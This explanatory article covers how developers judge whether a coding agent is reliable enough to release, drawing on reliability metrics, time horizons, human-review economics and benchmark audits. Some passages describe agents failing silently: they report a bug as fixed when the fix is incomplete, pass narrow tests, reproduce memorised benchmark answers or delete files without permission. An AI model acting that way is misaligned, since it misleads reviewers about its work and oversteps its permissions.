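# Deciding when a coding model is good enough to release as a product

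## What is released: model, harness and product

A coding agent is a language model that carries out programming tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands in a loop. A programmer gives it a job, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and reviews the result some minutes later. OpenAI sells one called Codex, and Anthropic sells Claude Code, which it first developed using quick feedback from employees and outside users. Both companies put new models into these agents from time to time, and each time someone has to decide whether the new version is good enough for the public.

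The release decision covers the harness and the product as well as the model. The model is the trained neural network, which takes in text and produces text but can't open a file or run a test by itself. The harness is the software around the model: its instructions, tools, permissions, memory handling and default settings. The product is what a customer signs up for, which is one or more models in a harness, plus an interface, a price, usage limits and some support.

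Names can mislead because the same one may refer to a model or a product. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), from May of that year, describes Codex as a product that runs on codex-1, a version of the general-purpose model o3 optimised for software engineering. Bolin (2026), an OpenAI engineer, writes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the company uses the name for several products, including a command-line program, a cloud service and a code editor extension, all running on one harness. In 2021, "Codex" meant a model with no agent around it, and older articles about Codex usually concern that model. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI — as an Agent* traces the change.

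A test score measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states explicitly. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce the results of published research. A researcher then found faulty grading and ambiguous tasks. After the team fixed these and moved the model to a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic does not say how much of the gain came from each change. Companies can also adapt the model and harness to each other. OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex specifically for the Codex harness and also tuned the harness's prompt, tool definitions and loop. A company can therefore change what users experience without changing the model.

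### From bug report to tested change

To illustrate the testing of coding agents, Anthropic uses a small security bug that lets people log in when the password field is empty. Bolin's account of the Codex harness lets the reader follow an agent through fixing a bug like this.

The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the tools the model may request, rules on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current working folder and, last, the user's bug report. It sends the prompt to the model, which replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. Here the first reply would probably be a request to print the file that handles logins. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The next reply might request an edit that rejects empty passwords, and the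 one after that a run of the tests. If a test fails, the harness adds the error text to the prompt and the model can try again. The loop stops when the model replies without a tool call, for example with a note that the login bug is fixed, and control returns to the user.

The bug report mentions an empty password, but a program can also receive no password value at all. Anthropic's version of the task tests both cases, and an agent that fixes only the reported one leaves the other vulnerable. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, by Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026), lists similar everyday failures: the agent guesses at an unclear request instead of asking, hands in its work without running the tests, or invents a command option that does not exist.

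The closing message is another weak point, because it ends the loop and nothing in the basic loop that Bolin describes checks whether it is true. Anthropic therefore separates the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the system afterwards. For the login bug, the outcome is whether the program now rejects both kinds of bad password. Anthropic's example also checks that the security log shows a blocked attempt.

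Longer jobs are more error-prone because each query to the model includes the results of earlier steps, including any mistakes. If an agent gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will complete all 50 without error about 60% of the time. Real agents do correct mistakes, often because a failing test exposes them, so this is an illustration, not an estimate. Long jobs can also reach the limit of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in and produce in one query. Codex handles this by replacing a long conversation with a shorter version, which may omit details the agent needs later.

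Permissions determine how much damage a mistake can do, so the same model with the same error rate can pose different risks on different machines. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can reach, applies only to the command-line tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

### The stages of release

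Software companies rarely release a product straight from the laboratory to the general public. Four stages are common in the release of coding agents, although companies define them differently.

| Stage | Who uses it | What the developer promises | What it newly puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff, in real work | Nothing | The company's own code and systems |
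| Private testing | Invited outsiders, often under an agreement | Very little; the product may never appear | The code of a few partners who know the terms |
| Research preview | Outside users, sometimes more than a million | An unfinished product that may change or vanish | Strangers' code, and anyone whom a malicious user targets |
| General availability | Any customer | A stable, supported product | Businesses that come to depend on it |

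The word "preview" has no standard meaning. Google Cloud intends its previews for test environments only, gives no service guarantee for them and says that they last about six months on average. Anthropic's *Available beta and research preview features* (2026) places a research preview earlier than a beta and warns that some features never move past either stage. Yet in Anthropic's *Features overview*, written for programmers who build on its models, a beta may itself be called a "research preview". OpenAI's *Feature Maturity* grades parts of Codex from experimental through beta to stable, and describes betas as acceptable for most pilots. One product can also be at several stages at once. In April 2026, Anthropic listed the desktop version of Claude Code as a beta and the web version as a research preview.

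Each stage needs its own decision because it brings in new users. Employees know the tool's quirks and can ask the team that built it for help. Invited companies bring unfamiliar code, but they have agreed to the conditions. A preview that anyone can join also admits people who want to write malicious software, and months of trouble-free use by staff are very weak evidence of how those people will use the tool. General availability adds customers who will run their businesses on the product and cannot easily leave. Anthropic's documentation, however, allows a feature to enter at any stage and skip others.

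### From GPT-2 to coding agents

Staged release of language models goes back to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first published only the smallest of its four sizes, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. It released the next two sizes in May and August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases it studied misuse with outside partners, and in August it wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use could still change the plan.

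OpenAI reported no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the largest model's text barely more credible than that of the next size down (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). The lack of evidence of misuse is less reassuring than it may seem, because Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that skilled groups, such as those backed by governments, are hard to observe. By August OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, so withholding it could no longer keep the technique out of reach. Staged release remained in use after GPT-2, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes the time between stages as time to watch for malicious use and study possible harms.

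On 29 June 2021 GitHub (2021), the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, opened a technical preview of Copilot with a limited number of places. Copilot used OpenAI's Codex model to suggest lines or whole functions as a programmer typed. Hundreds of developers were already using it internally every day, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot, an AI Pair Programmer, Is Coming to VS Code/Visual Studio* (2021), and GitHub planned a paid version only if the preview went well. That August OpenAI (2021) offered Codex itself to outside developers in a private beta, reviewing applications and expanding access gradually.

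GitHub (2022) opened Copilot to all developers on 21 June 2022 for $10 a month, while OpenAI withdrew the Codex model in March 2023, after more than a year in beta. In *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, the programmer Willison criticised the three days' notice and thought it shook developers' confidence in OpenAI as a platform.

Agents followed in 2025, including OpenAI's command-line version of Codex in April and its cloud version in May. GitHub had warned users of the Copilot preview that the tool did not test the code it suggested and that the code might not run. An agent can run tests, but it needs permission to execute commands.

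### Three questions inside "good enough"

Calling a coding agent good enough may mean that it can do the work, that it is worth using, or that it is safe to offer. Each claim needs different evidence, and an agent often meets one standard but not another.

Developers mostly use tests before release to find out whether an agent can do the work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of grading, which lets developers compare systems. In 2021, GitHub ran a simple benchmark that removed the bodies of Python functions from open-source projects and had Copilot fill them in. Copilot got 43% right on the first try and 57% when allowed ten attempts. These figures may overstate its ability, because the Codex model was trained on public code from GitHub that may have included some of the answers.

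By that measure, Copilot failed more often than not on its first try, but programmers used it anyway. ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness* reports that developers accepted only 26% of its suggestions. In the same period, GitHub counted more than 1.2 million developers in the preview and said that Copilot was writing nearly 40% of the code in popular languages, in files where it was switched on. Both percentages come from GitHub, and neither measures whether the accepted code was correct. A low acceptance rate is compatible with heavy use because a programmer can dismiss a bad suggestion with a glance and a keystroke.

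A success rate that is tolerable in an autocomplete tool could easily make an agent a waste of time, because each attempt takes longer to run and check. In 2025, OpenAI put a typical Codex task at between 1 and 30 minutes, and the result can be a change across several files that a person must read. Whether a product is worth using therefore depends on its price, its speed and the effort of checking its work, and developers learn about these mainly from real users. One method is the A/B test, in which a company gives two versions of a product to different groups of users at the same time and compares the results.

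Safety covers both accidents and deliberate misuse. A system card is a document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and known limits, usually at release. OpenAI published a similar, earlier kind of document, called a model card, with GPT-2, and in 2025 it added a supplement for Codex to the o3 system card. Safety alone can delay a release. OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 because it worried that they wrote well enough to deceive people.

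Coding agents make the problem harder. In 2021 OpenAI observed that GPT-3, its text generator of the time, could affect the world only "through the mind of the reader", whereas a model that writes working code can operate other software. OpenAI later trained codex-1 to refuse requests for malicious software, but noted that legitimate work on operating system kernels can use the same techniques. Making an agent better at such work can therefore make it harder to offer safely.

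## What "reliable enough" means for a coding agent

Suppose two coding agents each complete 90% of a company's programming tasks. Agent A fails at all database changes, which make up a tenth of the work, and succeeds at everything else. Agent B fails at random on about one task in ten. Programmers using agent A will soon learn to make database changes themselves and leave the rest to the agent. Programmers using agent B can't tell in advance which results will be wrong, so they have to check all of them.

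Reliability covers this difference. It means how dependably an agent succeeds over repeated and varied attempts, and how limited and predictable its failures are.

### Succeeding every time

One measure of dependability is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench introduced it in 2024. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass^k = p^k, which is how *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) defines it for a single task. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would then have a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding eight times in a row.

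A similar-looking measure, pass@k, gives the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent and eight attempts, it is above 99.99%. GitHub's 57% figure for Copilot was a pass@k score with ten attempts. Pass@k is a fair measure if someone can easily recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, but a team that runs an agent overnight and uses whatever it produces gets only one attempt.

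Benchmarks average pass^k over many tasks, which distinguishes the two agents above. Agent A has a pass^8 of 90% because it always succeeds on the tasks it can do, while Agent B has a pass^8 of 43%. A large drop from the average success rate to pass^k therefore suggests that failures are scattered across tasks instead of concentrated in a few.

In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that gives coding agents three attempts per task, pass@3 scores (at least one success) were two to three times as high as pass^3 scores (success on all three). *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage analysis rather than programming, found that consistency also depends on the type of task. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, pass^3 equalled pass@3 on one category, so each task in it came out the same way all three times. On another category, 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026)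 notes that researchers too often report a success rate from a single run, which can't show how consistent an agent is.

Estimates of pass^k from a few runs can be very imprecise. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials and puts its pass^8 at 2.2%, whereas raising 0.8 to the eighth power gives 17%. The 2.2% is 1 in 45, because there are 45 ways to pick eight of the ten trials and only one contains no failure. This method is right on average over many evaluations, but with ten trials it is extremely coarse. Nine successes would have given 20%, and ten would have given 100%. *AgentWorld* presents the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but ten trials are too few to establish that.

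### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Success also depends heavily on the size of the task. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, keeps a running list of results.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how time horizons are measured. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do most of them and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%. It measures task difficulty,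 so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. The people METR times start each task without background knowledge, as a new hire would, and someone who knew the project would probably be faster.

Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon sharply. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its list in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. The gap may be larger, because METR warns that its tasks cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The choice of success rate can also reverse a ranking. When METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was the longest published up to then. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reports an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes for the model, compared with 32 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.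 A company that needed an 80% success rate would have had reason to choose GPT-5.1-Codex-Max despite its shorter 50% horizon.

Neither figure is close to what most people would call reliable, and METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single broken task could shift the result. The curve itself shows the difficulty. It has roughly the form

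chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off. Opus 4.5's two horizons imply a b of about 0.58, which would put its 99% horizon at 7 seconds. That is absurd as a description of the model and only shows that the curve can't be stretched so far. METR does expect horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% ones, though this is an extrapolation too.

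The shape of the curve is open to dispute. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

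A 50% horizon also does not mean that an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on every task of that length. METR examined a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. On these tasks, it behaved partly like agent A and partly like agent B.

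Real programming work is less tidy than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and automatic grading. METR acknowledges this and reports that models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. METR has since broadened its tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tests include much longer, more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

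In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam is advocating a position, and most of his evidence comes from one company. But his point fits METR's own caveats, and it suggests that a developer should treat a horizon as a rough upper limit on the size of job its agent can take on.

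### Four dimensions of reliability

Engineers who certify aircraft or nuclear plants do not judge a system by its average success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on these fields to divide reliability into four dimensions and defines twelve metrics to measure them.

| Dimension | Question | Example in a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | It fixes a bug on Monday and fails at the same bug on Tuesday |
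| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes in wording, tools or conditions? | It fails because the user wrote "end" instead of "cancel" |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is likely to be wrong? | It claims 90% confidence and is right 55% of the time |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how bad is the damage? | It deletes a file it had no permission to touch |

Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to remove the effect of raw ability. For consistency of outcomes, for example, an agent's score on one task is (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Agent A would score 1 on this metric and agent B 0.64. A high score therefore means little by itself, and the researchers intend the metrics to be used alongside accuracy.

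They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The team left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each model attempted every task five times. The team also reworded each instruction five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time and changed the format of the data the tools returned. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

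Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a good deal but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents often failed when they repeated tasks they could solve, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so. Agents handled broken tools well but were still sensitive to rewording. Their stated confidence came to match their success rates more closely, but on GAIA it did not get better at separating solved tasks from failed ones. The most recent models broke far fewer rules.

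How far this applies to coding agents is unclear. Neither benchmark tests programming, and each ran in a single harness. Rabanser and colleagues leave Claude Code and Codex to future work. They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever the model allowed it. This may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs to be measured as models improve, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways unless that accuracy is 100%. They accept that a model that never failed would be perfectly consistent and could be fully confident, but current models are far from perfect and researchers keep writing harder tests. Their results support this argument, though not conclusively, since better models did improve on some dimensions of reliability.

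The researchers leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They suggest treating safety as a hard limit instead. They also recommend that a company set minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a trial to real use, but they do not say what those levels should be.

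### Adding a human reviewer

Few teams let an agent work entirely alone, so they care about how reliable the agent and its reviewers are together. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Scale AI, proposes a method for measuring this, called READY. The method searches for the cheapest rule for human oversight that meets a reliability target, then checks the rule on cases not used to choose it.

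Their test case was auditing patient records, for instance deciding whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Sixteen agent systems each judged 750 cases and stated how confident they were. The oversight rule was a cut-off: the team accepts any answer above a certain confidence and sends the rest to a clinician. If c is the share of answers accepted, a is the agent's success rate on those and h is the reviewers' success rate, then

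reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Chatrath and colleagues used 375 cases to find the cut-off that sent the fewest answers to review while still beating their 76% reliability target by five percentage points. They then applied that cut-off unchanged to the other 375. To qualify, a system needed the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on its reliability to clear the target.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify, GPT-5.4 needed humans to review 39.2% of its answers, and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's did. The published figures imply that about 84% of Sonnet 5's answers accepted without review were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

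The comparison is imprecise because systems state their confidence in a limited number of steps and can overshoot the target. Of two other systems with identical accuracy, the one with the better confidence signal needed nearly twice as much review (61.9% against 33.9%). Chatrath and colleagues report this problem and prefer to compare systems across a range of targets. The open model GLM-5.2 reached 76.2% with review of only 10.9% of its answers, but it did not qualify on the held-out check because its lower bound was 72.5%. Of the rules they tried across different targets, 95% would have qualified with the five-point margin, compared with only 46% without it.

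The main weakness is that no clinician reviewed any cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the escalated cases right, so no system could exceed 90%, however much review it received. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4 would need them to be right about 80% of the time. Chatrath and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The numbers don't apply to programming, although many of the systems ran in Claude Code or Codex, but the method could if a sign such as failing tests replaced stated confidence.

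### When an agent is worth using

READY takes the reliability target as given. A programmer deciding whether to hand a task to an agent can work out a target from the time at stake:

Gain = pT − r − (1 − p)c

A coding agent breaks even on time when its success rate is p = (r + c) / (T + c), where T is the time saved when it succeeds, r is the time spent reviewing its work and c is the time spent cleaning up after a failure.

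Suppose a task takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand and reviewing an agent's attempt takes 15. If the attempt fails, the programmer spends 20 minutes cleaning up and then does the task by hand. The agent breaks even on time if it succeeds in 35/80, or 44%, of attempts. An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can therefore be worth using, which helps explain why programmers took up early tools with modest scores. The times in this example are invented, and measuring how much time programmers really save requires studies of users.

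The calculation holds only if the reviewer catches every failure. Suppose instead that the reviewer misses one failure in ten, and that each missed failure wastes 600 minutes because it reaches customers before anyone notices. The average time lost per failure is then 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 600, or 78 minutes, and the break-even rate rises to 93/138, or 67%.

| Situation | Review (minutes) | Average cost of a failure (minutes) | Break-even success rate |
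|---|---|---|---|
| Review catches every failure | 15 | 20 | 44% |
| Slower review catches every failure | 30 | 20 | 63% |
| Review misses one in ten; a missed failure costs 600 minutes | 15 | 78 | 67% |
| Review misses one in ten; a missed failure costs 6,000 minutes | 15 | 618 | 93% |

The agent is the same in all four rows, so the success rate it needs depends on how well people check its work and how serious a failure is. Better checking is not always worth the time. In this example, the 30-minute review that catches every failure beats the 15-minute review that misses one in ten only if the agent succeeds less than 74% of the time. Above that rate, failures are too rare to justify the extra 15 minutes per task. This may be why people check a good agent less carefully, which is sensible only as long as the missed failures remain minor.

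The formula can also be used to estimate the benefit of predictable failures. With the values in the third row, agent B saves its users about 31 minutes per task. Agent A's users make the database changes themselves and save 45 minutes on each of the other tasks, for an average of about 40 minutes across all tasks. If they came to trust agent A enough to stop reviewing its work on those other tasks, the average would rise to 54 minutes.

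### How many trials prove a claim

Once a team knows the success rate it needs, it has to show that the agent reaches it. A string of successes is weaker evidence than it seems. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that if every observed run succeeds, the usual formula gives an error margin of zero, even though the true success rate may be below 100%.

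A developer can claim a success rate of at least 95%, with 95% confidence, after 59 trials without a failure. If the true rate were below 95%, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be less than 0.95^59, or 4.8%, which is within the 5% allowed at 95% confidence. Fewer trials aren't enough, since 0.95^58 is 5.1%.

By the same reasoning, a claim of "at least 99%" requires 299 trials without a failure, and 99.9% requires 2,995. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials is three divided by the failure rate the developer wants to rule out. If one trial fails, the 95% claim requires 93 trials instead of 59. To claim a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, the developer must show a success rate of about 98.7% per attempt, which takes 228 trials without a failure.

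Common practice falls far short of this for individual tasks. Three successes out of three support only a claim that the agent's success rate is at least 37%. A perfect score supports 55% with the five runs per task that Rabanser and colleagues used, 61% with METR's six, and 86% with the 20 that *One Success Isn't Reliability* ran on each of its 507 tasks. Researchers who run hundreds of tasks can still estimate the average success rate well, but they learn little about whether an agent is dependable on any one task.

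The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the work that users will bring. If an agent fixes the same login bug 59 times, that shows it can fix that bug. Testing it once on each of 59 different tasks drawn at random from real work gives evidence about its average performance on that work, but not about its reliability on any particular task. Chatrath and colleagues likewise do not count repeated runs of one case as separate cases. The grading must also be correct, and a flawed benchmark may grade incorrectly.

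### Visible and silent failures

A success rate counts all failures equally. Imagine two agents that each succeed 80% of the time on every task. When the first agent fails, either the tests fail or it reports that it could not finish, so the reviewer always notices. The second agent fails silently, submitting code that looks right and reporting that the bug is fixed. For example, an agent that fixes only the reported case of the login bug will pass every test that covers only that case.

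The two agents have the same average success rate and the same pass^8 of 17%, and METR's method would give them the same time horizon. With the figures used above, the visible agent saves its user 29 minutes per task. If the reviewer misses half of the silent agent's failures, and each missed failure takes up 600 minutes, the silent agent's user loses 29 minutes per task. The silent agent would have to succeed on 88% of tasks for its user to break even.

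A better reviewer or better tests would narrow the gap between the two agents, but the agent largely determines how hard its failures are to see, for example by whether it runs the tests before it finishes and whether it reports the parts it skipped. A definition of reliability that ignored this would rate the two agents as equal, when most teams would want only one of them. A definition that ignored severity would have the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that both succeed 80% of the time, but one sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder while the other sometimes permanently deletes shared documents.

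The definition should therefore include predictability and safety. They are harder to measure than success because silent failures are, by definition, the ones that the available tests miss. An agent's developer can grade it with hidden tests, but users have no such tests for their own code.

### One threshold for every user

If the right threshold depends on how long the user spends on review and how much harm a failure does, a developer that releases one product to everyone can't choose a number that suits them all. A hobbyist building a small game might spend 5 minutes reviewing the result and lose another 5 if it fails. If the task would take 60 minutes by hand, an agent that succeeds about 15% of the time is enough. For a bank changing its payment system, 93% could be too low. Any single threshold will either keep a useful tool from the hobbyist or give the bank one that it shouldn't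 use.

No single number can define "reliable enough" for every team, but a developer can still publish how often its agent fails, in what ways and under what conditions, and let each team decide how much those failures matter for its work. READY's results are conditional in this way, and Rabanser and colleagues likewise expect users to weight the dimensions of reliability to fit their purpose. For example, giving the same answer every time doesn't make a brainstorming tool better.

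A developer can also vary how much the agent may do alone. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent should be more reliable the more autonomy it has, and that one that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when left unattended. The same model could then ship with a default setting that asks permission before running commands, and a company could apply a stricter standard before letting the agent work unsupervised.

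Leaving the threshold to users works less well when a failure harms someone else. A small shop may decide that a quick look at the agent's code is enough, but a faulty login would expose its customers' accounts. Users also have to guess how many failures their own review misses. For severe failures, the model's developer therefore needs a minimum standard that doesn't depend on what each user would accept, especially since rare failures add up over a large number of users.

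## Benchmarks and internal tests as evidence for release

Before outsiders try a new coding agent, much of what its developer knows about its reliability comes from offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed tasks without live users. Some are public benchmarks that any developer can run, and others are private to one company. The Decoder notes that Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cite public scores to show their models' progress. But within about five months in 2026, OpenAI advised against relying on two of the most widely used coding benchmarks.

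### How a coding benchmark scores an agent

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, takes its tasks from problems that programmers had already solved. Each task starts with an issue, a public bug report or feature request, from one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The task pairs the issue with the pull request that resolved it. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a project's maintainers merge into the main code if they approve it. The agent receives the issue text and a snapshot of the project from just before the fix.

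When the agent finishes, the grader applies the agent's changes and runs two groups of tests that the agent has not seen. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. The second group passes on the old code and should still pass, which catches fixes that break something else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the agent's score is the share of tasks it solves.

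In one task, the agent must fix Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, so that it no longer ignores type hints. The original fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name. The issue never mentions the name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails because the tests crash before they check what its code does.

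### Two audits by OpenAI

In 2024 OpenAI worked with software engineers to remove faults like this. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress on it had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

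OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one particular implementation, as in the Pyreverse task. In another 18.8%, they checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. For example, one task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

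The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them, and unfair tests are most likely to turn up there. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. An agent that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best models already scored 81%, so the benchmark could measure little further improvement.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. The projects in SWE-bench are public, and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests needed a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce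 the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers while it asked the questions, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much. OpenAI does not estimate how many points this exposure adds to a score.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It retracted that recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI screened all the public tasks with an automated filter, which flagged 286. Agents running on Codex then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment, identifying 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated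 that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

The true share of broken tasks could be higher, since neither review covered the tasks that the filter let through. Overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions lower scores by making agents fail unfairly, while tests that check too little raise scores by letting incomplete fixes pass. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones could score at most about 70%. The model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed some broken tasks, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memorized solutions.

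### Whether maintainers would merge the code

Even fair tests check only what code does, but maintainers also care about how it is written. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's issues. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Four of the models were Anthropic's, which METR chose because they had led the benchmark for most of its history. Anthropic's lead also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to retire the benchmark, although METR's results support OpenAI's doubts about it.

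The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested changes. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI. It also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection partly reflects who is reviewing. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

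After this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automated scores, compared with 35 points below without it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They rejected some for style or project conventions, and others because the patch broke other code or did not properly solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes under automated grading and about 8 minutes under maintainer review, though METR warns that SWE-bench tasks give unstable estimates.

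The study does not show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches after comments, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. METR told reviewers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents, but some reviewers may have recognised the human patches, which would have raised the 68% baseline and made the agents look worse. Newer models may do better. For a release decision, the pass rate is best read as the share of tasks on which an agent produces a plausible first draft.

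### FrontierCode

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around whether a maintainer would merge the code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes its 150 tasks. More than 20 open-source maintainers created the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge code that failed them. An attempt that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted total of the criteria that the code meets.

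Unlike SWE-bench, FrontierCode uses a language model on complex tasks to adapt its hidden tests to the names and structure of the agent's code, which would avoid the `get_annotation` problem. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original, unfixed code. They should fail there, because a test that passes does not detect the bug. Other checks limit which files an agent may change and by how much, and a language model assesses readability and style.

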